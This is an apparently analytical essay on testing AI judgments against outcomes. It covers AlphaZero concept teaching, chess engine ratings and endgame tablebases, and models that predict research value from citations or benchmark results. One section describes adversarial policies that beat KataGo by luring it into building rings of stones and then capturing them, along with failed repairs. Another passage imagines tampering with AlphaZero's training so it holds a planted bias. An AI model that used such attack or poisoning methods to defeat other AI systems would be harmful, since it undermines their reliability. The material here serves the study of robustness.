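Suppose AlphaZero is wrong on the same share $e$ of the puzzles before and after the lesson. The gain in accuracy is then at least the gain in agreement with AlphaZero minus $2e$. Ignoring sampling error, a 22-point rise in agreement therefore guarantees some rise in accuracy if $e$ is below 11%.

An error rate below 11% is easy to believe for AlphaZero in ordinary positions, because it is far stronger than any human. Its mistakes are probably more common in the positions Schut and colleagues used, which they selected because AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves.

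As a safeguard against this, Schut and colleagues kept a puzzle only if the results of self-play matched AlphaZero's evaluation. For example, if AlphaZero rated a position as clearly better for White but White didn't do well when the program played it out against itself, they discarded the puzzle. The rules of chess decide those results, so the check doesn't rely only on the network's opinion. It is still limited, because AlphaZero plays both sides and self-play won't reveal a resource for Black that the program always misses. Confirming the value of a position also doesn't show that the grandmaster's move was worse.

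If someone had tampered with AlphaZero's training so that it overvalued early attacks with the rook's pawn, the discovery method would find vectors for those attacks. A student network could learn them, and the novelty filter would probably keep them because strong humans don't play that way. Grandmasters who studied the solutions would push their rook's pawns more and score higher. Of the steps described here, only the comparison with self-play could expose the fault.

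Schut and colleagues therefore conflated usefulness with agreement with AlphaZero, both in their definition and in the teachability test. In chess, the mistake probably does little harm, because AlphaZero is so strong and the puzzles passed a check against results. They were more careful elsewhere, comparing concept lessons with general lessons for the network and measuring novelty separately from teachability. But evidence that AlphaZero is usually right has to come from games, not from the teaching results.

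### A "practically" wrong move

Schut and colleagues quote one grandmaster's verdict on a move AlphaZero chose: "Practically definitely a wrong move". Chess players usually use "practically" to mean in a real game, against a human opponent and a clock. A move can be correct in theory but a poor practical choice if it needs ten precise follow-up moves, or if another move sets the opponent harder problems.

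So the player and AlphaZero could both be right. The numbers below are invented and describe two moves in the same position. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

| What "better" refers to | AlphaZero's move | The grandmaster's move |
|---|---|---|
| Result if both sides play perfectly | Draw | Draw |
| Average score when AlphaZero plays itself | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Average score between grandmasters | 0.47 | 0.55 |

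The moves are equally good by the first standard, but AlphaZero's is better by the second and the grandmaster's is better by the third. Marking the grandmaster wrong means choosing the second standard. Schut and colleagues recognize this difference in aims, noting that AlphaZero learned to play optimally rather than competitively, whereas human players can exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy.

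Drawn positions cause a related problem, and the preprint includes one that made an uninformative puzzle. If several moves keep the draw, a player can choose a different one from AlphaZero without making a mistake, but the scoring still marks it wrong. The inequality above is also unreliable then, because it assumes a single right move.

The choice of standard matters more in research than in chess. A project might be an excellent choice for an institute with 40 engineers but a poor one for a doctoral student. A model that ranks it highly could be right about average citations and still give the person asking a poor recommendation.

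### How the claims changed between 2023 and 2025

In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues raise the problem of extracting and learning from an AI system's hidden knowledge and write, "we show that this is possible". They are just as confident in the summary that opens the 2025 journal version, where they say that machine-guided discovery and teaching "is possible at the highest human level". They are more cautious in a different abstract for the same article, on the website of Schut's research group at Oxford, where they call the human study preliminary and small. In the body of the article, they add that with so few participants, the result is only a proof of concept.

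The body of the journal version is also more careful about what the scores mean. The results column counts puzzles solved "according to AZ's solution", and Schut and colleagues write that the results suggest an improvement in finding moves aligned with AlphaZero's choices, which accurately describes what the grandmasters did. In their closing discussion, they say that drawing statistical conclusions would need a larger study, even though they report a statistically significant result a few pages earlier. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them. This would help players learn, and might reveal puzzles where their move was just as good.

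The revision addressed the sample size, but it did not change the definition of usefulness or soften the claim about it in the same way. In the conclusion, the researchers still say they ensured each concept was useful by verifying that another AI agent could learn it.

Later work sometimes omits the caveats. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) cites the preprint as having successfully taught the concepts to four grandmasters, "showing that the concepts were alien, but learnable". The evidence that they were learnable comes from 13 concepts, each tested with four puzzles before teaching and four after. The claim that they were alien rests mainly on the novelty filter, which compares games and can't detect an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play.

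### A research-value model as the teacher

Suppose researchers repeat the procedure with a research-value model. They extract concepts, keep those that a student network can learn and that human rankings don't reflect, and show experts pairs of papers with the model's answers. The experts then judge new pairs, and their agreement with the model rises by 22 points, as the grandmasters' did.

Scientific Judge, the citation model of Tong and colleagues, was wrong on 17.3% of its test pairs. By the inequality above, a rise in agreement guarantees a rise in accuracy only if it exceeds twice that error rate, or 34.6 points. With a 22-point rise in agreement, the experts' accuracy at predicting citations could have fallen by as much as 12.6 points.

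The average case is better than this worst case, but the filters would make it worse than the headline accuracy suggests, because they select cases where the model and people disagree. Suppose the model and an expert make their mistakes independently.

| Model's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Model's accuracy where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 98% |
| 82.7% | 70% | 67% |
| 82.7% | 80% | 54% |

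A nearly perfect teacher is still nearly always right when it disagrees with an expert. A teacher with 82.7% accuracy is right in only two-thirds of its disagreements with the weaker expert and in little more than half of those with the stronger one. These figures are averages over all disagreements, so the model could still be wrong most of the time on a single concept, such as fashionable vocabulary.

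In such a study, fashionable vocabulary would pass the teachability filter because it is easy to learn from examples, and it could pass a novelty filter because careful experts try to ignore it. Schut and colleagues could use self-play to discard bad puzzles, but a research-value model has no equivalent check because it can't carry out the projects it ranks.

The experiment would still be useful. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes to judge how well a person understands a machine's concept by how well they predict it on new examples, using the machine's answers as the ground truth. One of its examples is a superhuman chess concept. By that standard, experts who learned to predict the model's rankings would have understood something about it. They might even be able to describe what they had learned, for example that the model ranks research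 with buzzwords higher, and others could then test that pattern against outcomes.

The study would be more informative about research if the researchers chose test pairs with known outcomes, half of which the model got wrong. In the invented results below, an expert judges 100 such pairs.

| | Before the lesson | After, if the expert learned to copy the model | After, if the expert learned about research |
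|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model on the 50 pairs it got right | 35 | 42 | 42 |
| Agrees with the model on the 50 pairs it got wrong | 15 | 30 | 12 |
| Total agreement | 50 | 72 | 54 |
| Right answers | 70 | 62 | 80 |

The first expert gains 22 points and the second gains 4 under the scoring that Schut and colleagues used. The first loses 8 points and the second gains 10 when they are scored against the outcomes.

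## Game results: whether an engine's judgments are right

The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, so researchers can check an engine's judgments against a standard independent of the engine. Match results test the engine as a whole. To test a single judgment, researchers can compare it with the position's exact value if the position is a solved endgame, or check it more roughly by playing on from the position.

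### What a rating supports

In a 100-game match in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%. The Elo system converts scores into rating differences. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, their expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

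so 64% corresponds to a gap of about 100 points. The gap describes AlphaZero's network and search together, playing one version of Stockfish.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) places one version of Leela at around 3050 on the human rating scale. It bases this estimate on Leela's score of 59%, give or take 3 percentage points, against Stockfish 13, and on someone else's estimate of Stockfish's rating. The score alone is consistent with a gap of about 42 to 85 rating points between the two engines, and any error in Stockfish's rating would carry over to Leela's.

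A high rating is good evidence that an engine's judgments are right on average, because an engine that misjudged most of its positions would lose. It is much weaker evidence that any one concept is right. A faulty concept that loses the engine half a point in 1% of games lowers its score by half a percentage point, or about 3.5 Elo points. If opponents have the same fault, they won't exploit it, and the engine may lose nothing.

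Engines with equal ratings can also have different weaknesses. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) set both engines to a rating of 2850 and compared the moves their networks chose without search. In won positions with a king and rook on each side, Stockfish's move gave up the win 1.63% of the time and Leela's 0.23%. With a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn, Stockfish did better, at 0.26% against Leela's 1.14%. The comparison is loose because an engine's rating setting may not reflect how strong its network is without search.

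### Exact answers from solved endgames

An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a given set of pieces if both sides play perfectly. Programs compute it by exhaustive retrograde analysis (Chessprogramming Wiki, *Endgame Tablebases*), starting from the checkmates and working backward to every position from which a player can force one. If neither side can force a win, the position is a draw. Tablebases now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

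*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines a mistake as a move that worsens the result the player would get under perfect play, so taking a slow route to a win doesn't count.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used this standard to test Leela on three- and four-piece endgames, in positions where the choice of move affects the result. It compared an early network with a much stronger one from the same training run. The totals below cover six four-piece endgames with 20.6 million positions. A simulation is one step of the tree search and usually evaluates one new position.

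| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| After 60 training updates | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strongest up to May 2021 | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

The strong network's judgments are nearly always right in these endgames, and search removes more than 98% of its remaining mistakes. But its error rate depends on the type of position. With a queen against a rook, the network without search erred in 0.15% of won positions and 2.01% of drawn ones, though only 3.4% of positions in that endgame are drawn.

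In one position, two king moves win, but Leela chose a third that only draws. Its value head rated the position after the drawing move at 0.91, close to a certain win, and the position after the better-rated winning move at 0.85. The search kept choosing the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. Because the position is a draw, we can tell that the 0.91 rating was wrong without relying on a stronger engine's judgment.

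Researchers can also use exact answers to connect an engine's mistakes to a concept. When Stockfish's network missed a win with a queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of cases, compared with 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues find this worrying because human players rarely miss the chance to take a last pawn. Tablebases can also support a causal claim about a position, because researchers can move one piece and look up the new result, whereas a funder can't rerun a project with one detail changed.

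Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, but a forced checkmate still proves who is winning. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions in a difficult puzzle without finding the forced mate. It spent 92.5% of the search on a different first move, partly because its network had given that move twice the probability of the right one. According to *Impartial Games* (2022), Leela tends to make such errors in positions where the result depends on whose turn it is, such as zugzwang, in which any move worsens the player's position.

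When there is no proof, researchers can play many games from a position and compare the results with the engine's evaluation. Schut and colleagues did this through self-play when they filtered their puzzles. The test is stricter if the opponent doesn't share the engine's habits, and strictest if the opponent was trained to exploit them.

### KataGo and the rings of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, called adversaries, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their method resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. The adversary can use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's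 replies but can't access the weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

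Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, which are similar to Leela's simulations. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits. A single rating for each player can't describe these results. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% would make the adversary about 620 points stronger than KataGo, yet human amateurs beat the adversary.

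KataGo's evaluations show that it lost because it misjudged positions. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, so the weakness isn't limited to a few memorized sequences.

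KataGo was acting on a false judgment. It uses its estimates of who is winning to guide the search that chooses its moves. When an estimate does not account for the danger to the ring, KataGo leaves the ring undefended. The capture then proves the estimate wrong under the rules of Go. KataGo's judgments are excellent on average, but this one is both used and false, in the terms applied to reusability and fashionable vocabulary.

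### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where an attack on a ring was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this repair and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large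 groups. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each repair.

| Repair | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move for the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

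All of these adversaries won by capturing rings. The transformer also lost, which is evidence that the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness in a December 2023 network by leading it to give away two stones for no benefit. This adversary won 91% of its games against the network at 512 visits.

The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network with both convolutional and transformer layers, which resisted known ring positions better but was not immune to them. There seems to be no repair published in 2025 or 2026 that withstands newly trained adversaries.

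The repaired networks had learned to handle the rings in their training without learning a rule that covered the next variant. Similarly, a research-value model trained to ignore one decade's fashionable vocabulary could still reward the next decade's.

### Behavior and internal concepts

The defeats show how KataGo plays and evaluates positions, but not which concept is behind the mistake. It would be natural to interpret KataGo's confidence as a judgment that the ring is safe, but the network may instead miscount the ring's escape routes or never treat the ring as one group.

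Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on positions with a ring and on nearly identical positions without one. The activations differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where to look, but the comparison didn't alter the channels to test their effect. A use check would copy those channels from the position without a ring into the position with one, then see whether KataGo's estimate changes or it defends the ring.

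Lost games can't establish Tseng and colleagues' claim that Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs learn easily. The network might represent the ring without using it, much as Leela finds some puzzle solutions in earlier layers but plays another move. A probe for rings would help distinguish these explanations.

### Ablating a concept and playing matches

Researchers can use games to check an engine's accuracy without relying on puzzle solutions. They ablate a concept, play the altered engine against the original, and convert the score into an Elo difference. Both versions should play each opening once as White and once as Black, with the same amount of search. If the altered engine scores 46%, the ablation has lowered its rating by about 28 points.

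The match also needs the same random-direction control as the use check. Researchers should run the match both with and without search, since search can correct a worse network's mistakes. They should also run it against other opponents, because the KataGo results show that strength against one opponent may not carry over to others.

Small effects take many games to detect. If half the games are draws, it takes about 600 games for a 20-point change to be twice its standard error, and about 20,000 for the 3.5-point change in the earlier example.

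Even if an engine plays clearly worse without a concept, the concept may be wrong. Suppose an engine overvalues both attacking chances and the safety of its own king, and the two errors usually cancel. Ablating the first error leaves nothing to offset the second, so the engine plays worse. The match measures whether the concept helps this engine, given everything else in it.

Ordinary matches can also miss an important fault, so someone who relied on them alone could discard a change that repairs it. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that stops KataGo from passing early, which changes its behavior and not a concept. Without search, KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it. If none were drawn, the rule lowered KataGo's rating by about 31 Elo points, although Wang and colleagues describe the two versions as about equally strong. Against the adversary that exploited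 early passing, KataGo lost 99.9% of its games without the rule and won all 1,000 with it.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports the closest test of an extracted concept. Karvonen trained a small language model on the text of 16 million human games, so it learned to predict human moves rather than to win. To get a vector for player skill, he subtracted the model's average activations in games between weak players from its average activations in games between strong players. He then added this vector to the model or subtracted it. Each version played 5,000 games from each kind of starting position against Stockfish's weakest setting.

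| Start of the game | Unaltered model's win rate | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the model normally predicts the moves of weak players after a random opening, which would explain why adding the vector helps so much in those games. The results are good evidence that the vector affects playing strength. But skill is a property of the players the model imitates, and we can't tell which of the model's ideas about chess are right from its ability to imitate better players.

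Nobody seems to have ablated an extracted chess concept, such as king safety, from an AlphaZero-style engine and measured the change in match results. Lovering and colleagues found that their Hex agent's Elo rating rose during training as its concepts became easier to read, but training could have improved both separately. *Playing Dumb* (2026) amplifies concept features in Maia-2, a model of human chess players, and measures the effect on the model's predicted moves.

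The direction in Leela that Sandmann and colleagues linked to the opponent's threats would be a good one to test in matches. Steering against it helped Leela solve more puzzles, but it may not help Leela win more games. Sandmann and colleagues did play matches between versions of Leela's policy network cut off at different layers. Leela abandons many correct puzzle solutions in the last layer, yet removing that layer lowered the network's rating from 2268 to 1670. Cutting a layer removes far more than one preference, but the result shows that puzzles can be a poor guide to what helps an engine win.

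## Research outcomes: what citations, benchmark results and executed projects can confirm

Research has no equivalent of an endgame tablebase, so anyone who builds a research-value model has to choose a recorded outcome and treat it as the right answer. Developers have mostly chosen citations or scores on benchmarks, the standard tests machine-learning researchers use to compare methods.

### Models trained on citations

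Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million on the preprint server arXiv. The papers in each pair are matched by narrow subject category and date, and the more cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count. Physics accounts for 83% of the pairs.

The 1,000 pairs in the main test have wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. The model compares each pair twice, once in each order, and scores a point only if it picks the more cited paper both times, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the score of the best version, which has 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. The 11-pair difference could easily be due to chance.

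A language model may have learned which older papers became famous. To check for this, Tong and colleagues tested 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the end of the data they used for training. The same version scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. It scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs from the last four months of 2025. Those papers appeared after the release of the model it was built on, so memory of them can't explain that result.

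The skill carries over less well to other fields. A version trained only on computer science scored 83.3% in mathematics and 70.9% in physics, gains of 3.4 and 6.5 points over the untrained model. The version trained on all the arXiv fields scored 70.6% on 160 pairs of biology preprints, judging nine more pairs correctly than the model did before training.

*MIRAI* (2026), which presents another citation model, cites earlier work that sorted papers above or below a citation cutoff with 80% accuracy using only their titles and abstracts.

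Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that Scientific Judge compares papers with different aims, so its judgments may reflect a topic's popularity or how an abstract phrases its results. They used a language model to extract each paper's research goal and main idea, leaving out the results. They then trained a model to predict from these which of five citation bands the paper fell in, from at most 0.32 citations a year to 40 or more. Its predictions were correct for 48.0% of 7,496 test papers and within one band for 90.6%, compared with 27.7% and 75.3% for GPT-5.

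The same objection applies to their model. They adjust citations for a paper's age but not for its field, and each goal in the data comes from one paper with one idea. The model can therefore gain accuracy by recognizing that a goal belongs to a highly cited field. Testing it on the goals with the ideas removed would show how much of its accuracy comes from this. Matching papers by subject category, as Tong and colleagues did, reduces this problem more effectively.

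### Models trained on benchmark results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system that predicts which of two ideas will win on more of the benchmarks, which is closer to predicting whether an idea works. The system reads a research goal and the two ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. They took the ideas and results from conference papers and paired ideas that were compared in the same paper, so that each pair was more likely to have been tested under similar conditions.

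A version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 pairs and given a tool for searching earlier papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, it got 29 right, while a majority vote of five experts on each pair got 22. Picking the best expert for each topic after the fact would have raised the human score to 27.

The test closest to a funder's problem used unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to beat, and the system predicted 21 of 33 results correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. They don't report how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If 21 lost, always predicting that the baseline would win would have scored the same.

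Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a similar set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, with a separate prediction for each benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% on the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Outside language processing, its score fell to 45.7%, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5. Part of the drop may be because that test set had no minimum gap between the two ideas' results, which can make the better idea harder to pick.

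Their best result on Wen and colleagues' test set was 67.5%. They compare it with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without training, but the trained system's 77% is the fairer comparison.

### From a model's accuracy to a single concept

All of these accuracies describe whole models, and an accurate model can still contain a misleading concept. An outcome check on a concept needs a different calculation. Take the $m$ test pairs in which one item clearly has more of the concept, and let $w$ be the number in which that item also has the better outcome. The concept's own success rate is

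$$q = \frac{w}{m}.$$

This formula doesn't include the model's accuracy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs differ clearly in reusability, and that the more reusable paper gets more citations in 100 of those 200. Then $q$ is 50%, and reusability doesn't predict citations in these pairs, however accurate the model is. With 200 pairs, $q$ would have to be about 57% or higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

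Wen and colleagues calculated something close to $q$ for hundreds of properties, though their aim was to check whether their system relied on superficial features. They showed a language model small groups of ideas that the system had preferred or rejected, and asked how the groups differed. One answer was that the preferred ideas made more use of advanced probability. They then went through every test pair and asked the language model whether the winning idea had more of each property than the losing one.

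The share of pairs with a "yes" is a rough check of the property against outcomes. Wen and colleagues used it only to discard properties with a share outside 25–75%. This filter suits a search for shortcuts, but a researcher who wants to learn what makes ideas work would probably start with the discarded properties above 75%.

For the 289 remaining properties, the system averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the winner had more of the property and 68.5% on the other pairs. It seems to rely somewhat on these properties or on features correlated with them. Wen and colleagues consider the system robust but admit that they can't rule out spurious features. They didn't ablate anything, so the accuracy gap is weaker evidence that the system uses these properties than an intervention on the activations would be.

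A property can also predict an outcome well and still be useless for the decision at hand. Newer methods tend to beat older ones on leaderboards, so recency may predict past leaderboard results, but it can't help a funder choose between two proposals submitted on the same day. Most of the models that Mule and colleagues trained favored newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. The version that did best on the two outside test sets often justified its choice by calling one idea more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

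### Concepts that predict citations for the wrong reasons

*How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) comes closer to the internal concepts at issue here. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many separate features, to find features that predict how highly cited a paper is. These fall into three groups. Some mark the type of paper, such as a survey of earlier work, some respond to keywords from emerging topics, and others respond to specialized academic language. The study links the first two groups to how easily readers discover a publication.

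Surveys tend to collect more citations, and many authors cite one because it saves them from citing 40 separate papers. A "survey" feature would therefore pass an outcome check on citations, and it would pass again on next year's papers, however many were tested. Testing on new papers can show whether the citation pattern persists, but not whether citations measure research value. Kale and colleagues removed 32,000 reviews and surveys from their data on the grounds that these mainly summarize other people's work. Removing them deals with one misleading concept, but it was possible only because someone had already recognized that the concept was misleading.

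A confounder is a third factor that affects both a concept and the outcome, as staffing did in the example of laboratories and tools. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) separates several influences on citations, including the authors' reputation, the venue's prestige, the topic's popularity and the quality of the writing.

**Topic popularity.** Work on a growing topic has more potential citers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) measured this effect while studying whether scientists who stay close to their earlier work have less impact. Growth in a scientist's topics was independently associated with higher impact, and topic popularity explained about a fifth of the penalty for staying close to earlier work. A confounder can thus leave most of a pattern unexplained, so identifying one isn't enough to dismiss a concept.

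**Author reputation.** Scientific Judge isn't given the authors' names, but the abstract can hint at who they are. A famous laboratory may have the money for experiments that others can't run, and the abstract will mention those experiments. Readers may then cite the paper because of the laboratory's name, while the model attributes the citations to the experiments.

A clear abstract may attract readers to a mediocre study. It may also be a sign of a careful author whose research is better. In that case, writing style is a useful predictor of research quality, but polishing the abstract wouldn't improve the research.

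Tong and colleagues ran two controlled comparisons. In the first, both papers in each of 541 pairs were linked to the same computer science professor and appeared in the same quarter and subject category. In the second, they used text similarity to find 245 pairs on closely related topics. Training improved the two main versions of the model by 8.3 to 11.8 points in these tests, so reputation and broad topic can't explain everything the model learned.

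The controls are good but incomplete. Two papers from the same professor can have different lead authors, and two papers on similar topics can differ in how fashionable their approach is. Neither test controls for writing style. Both use citations as the outcome, so they can show that the model's citation predictions depend on more than fame, but not that the model predicts any other outcome.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) applies a similar control to human judgment by comparing papers by the same author, which holds reputation and, roughly, topic fixed. It finds that the papers authors rank highest among their own submissions later collect more citations from others, among both accepted and rejected papers. Authors may still put more effort into promoting the paper they like best, which could explain some of the difference.

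### Why a second outcome is stronger evidence

Suppose that a paper's citations depend on its research value $V$, the popularity of its topic $P$, and luck that has nothing to do with the concept. Let $K$ be the paper's score on the concept. If citations are $C = V + P + \text{luck}$, then

$$\operatorname{cov}(K, C) = \operatorname{cov}(K, V) + \operatorname{cov}(K, P),$$

where the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. A positive result on the left could come from either term on the right. More citation data would measure their sum more precisely without separating them.

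A second outcome $R = V + N$, where $N$ is the other influences on it, helps if the concept is unrelated to $N$. The invented figures below compare three outcomes. In this example, online attention depends on value and popularity, as citations do.

| Concept | Covariance with value | Covariance with popularity | With citations | With online attention | With replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
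| Reusability | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fashionable vocabulary | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The model never trained on online attention, but using it as the second outcome doesn't separate the two concepts. Replication does separate them if popular topics replicate as often as others. So the second outcome must be new to the model and have different sources of error from the first.

Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on two such outcomes. Training raised its accuracy from 78.1% to 86.3% on 599 pairs labeled by Altmetric, a service that scores attention in news, social media, patents and policy documents. It also picked the submission with the better review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, up from 76.8% before training.

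The Altmetric result adds little evidence about research value. Popularity probably raises attention as much as it raises citations, and Tong and colleagues say the score measures attention rather than quality.

The review scores are more informative than citations, because reviewers judge a submission on more than its popularity. But reviewers can also favor a fashionable topic or a well-written abstract. The test pairs are also easy to rank, since they come from the best- and worst-rated 10% of submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The 88.5% on these pairs therefore may not be a better result than the 82.7% on citations.

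A stricter test would use only pairs of papers on which citations and reviews disagree, such as a highly cited paper with poor reviews and a little-cited one with excellent reviews. A model that had learned only what attracts citations would usually pick the paper that reviewers rated lower. Researchers could test a single concept the same way by calculating $q$ on those pairs.

Benchmark results would make a good second outcome for testing a concept from a citation model, because fame alone doesn't raise a method's score. But they have their own confounders, since a team may tune its new method more carefully than the older one it wants to beat, and popular approaches attract people who improve them.

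Ratings by other language models are a poor substitute for research outcomes. Tong and colleagues trained an idea-proposing model with Scientific Judge, and a panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. Kale and colleagues used language models to judge whether each generated idea was impactful compared with a real paper's idea. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the ideas as impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated only 19.9% that way. Both judges favored the trained version over the untrained one, but they differed fourfold on how many ideas were impactful, so their ratings can't replace a record of what happened. Neither team carried out the ideas.

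### An experiment that carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes closest to an experiment on research outcomes. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated proposals from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than proposals from human experts. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these proposals. They chose topics they knew, such as factuality or multilingual models, and then received a random idea from those topics without learning whether a person or the AI had written it.

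There were 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, all about new ways of prompting language models. The researchers had three months each and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives average scores out of 10.

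| Score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterward. The drop in the AI ideas' scores was significantly larger. But the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better after execution, because none of the final differences was statistically significant when Si and colleagues treated each project as one observation. Differences on four of the five main measures were significant when each review counted separately, but several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence.

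Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. These correlations are imprecise, since with 24 ideas a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. Still, if reviewers could reliably tell from descriptions which proposals would work, the relationship should have been clearer.

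The reviews help explain the drop. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing baselines, weak metrics and heavy computing requirements, which the proposals had given reviewers little reason to consider.

One AI proposal called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked it down for that. Six of the AI ideas lost a human evaluation this way, while none of the human ideas did. "Proposes an ambitious human study" may therefore be a concept that raises a proposal's score without being a good guide to the finished project. These substitutions explain only a small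 part of the overall drop in scores after execution, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' when Si and colleagues left those six out.

Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out and the others gave personal reasons, but people may find it easier to drop a project that is going badly. The final scores are still opinions, although the reviewers could see the results and code. The AI system was also built on a model from 2024, so we can infer little from its scores about the ideas of current systems.

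Random assignment lets Si and colleagues attribute differences in outcomes to the source of the ideas rather than to the people who carried them out. They can't attribute those differences to a single concept, such as reusability, because nobody chose at random which ideas had it. A funder could test reusability by paying for software engineers on randomly chosen grants, but detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% would take about 190 projects, or nearly 20,000 hours of work at 103 hours each.

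### Late and missing outcomes

Citations arrive slowly. Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, so a paper from January had about 18 months to collect them and a paper from December had about seven. Their 83.1% is therefore a score for predicting early citations.

Dividing a paper's citations by its age doesn't solve the problem. A paper might get 2 citations a year for five years and then 60 a year for the next five. Under the bands that Kale and colleagues use, it would count as "low" after five years and "high" after ten, when its average is 31 a year. A concept that marks slow-starting work would therefore fail an outcome check at five years but might pass at ten.

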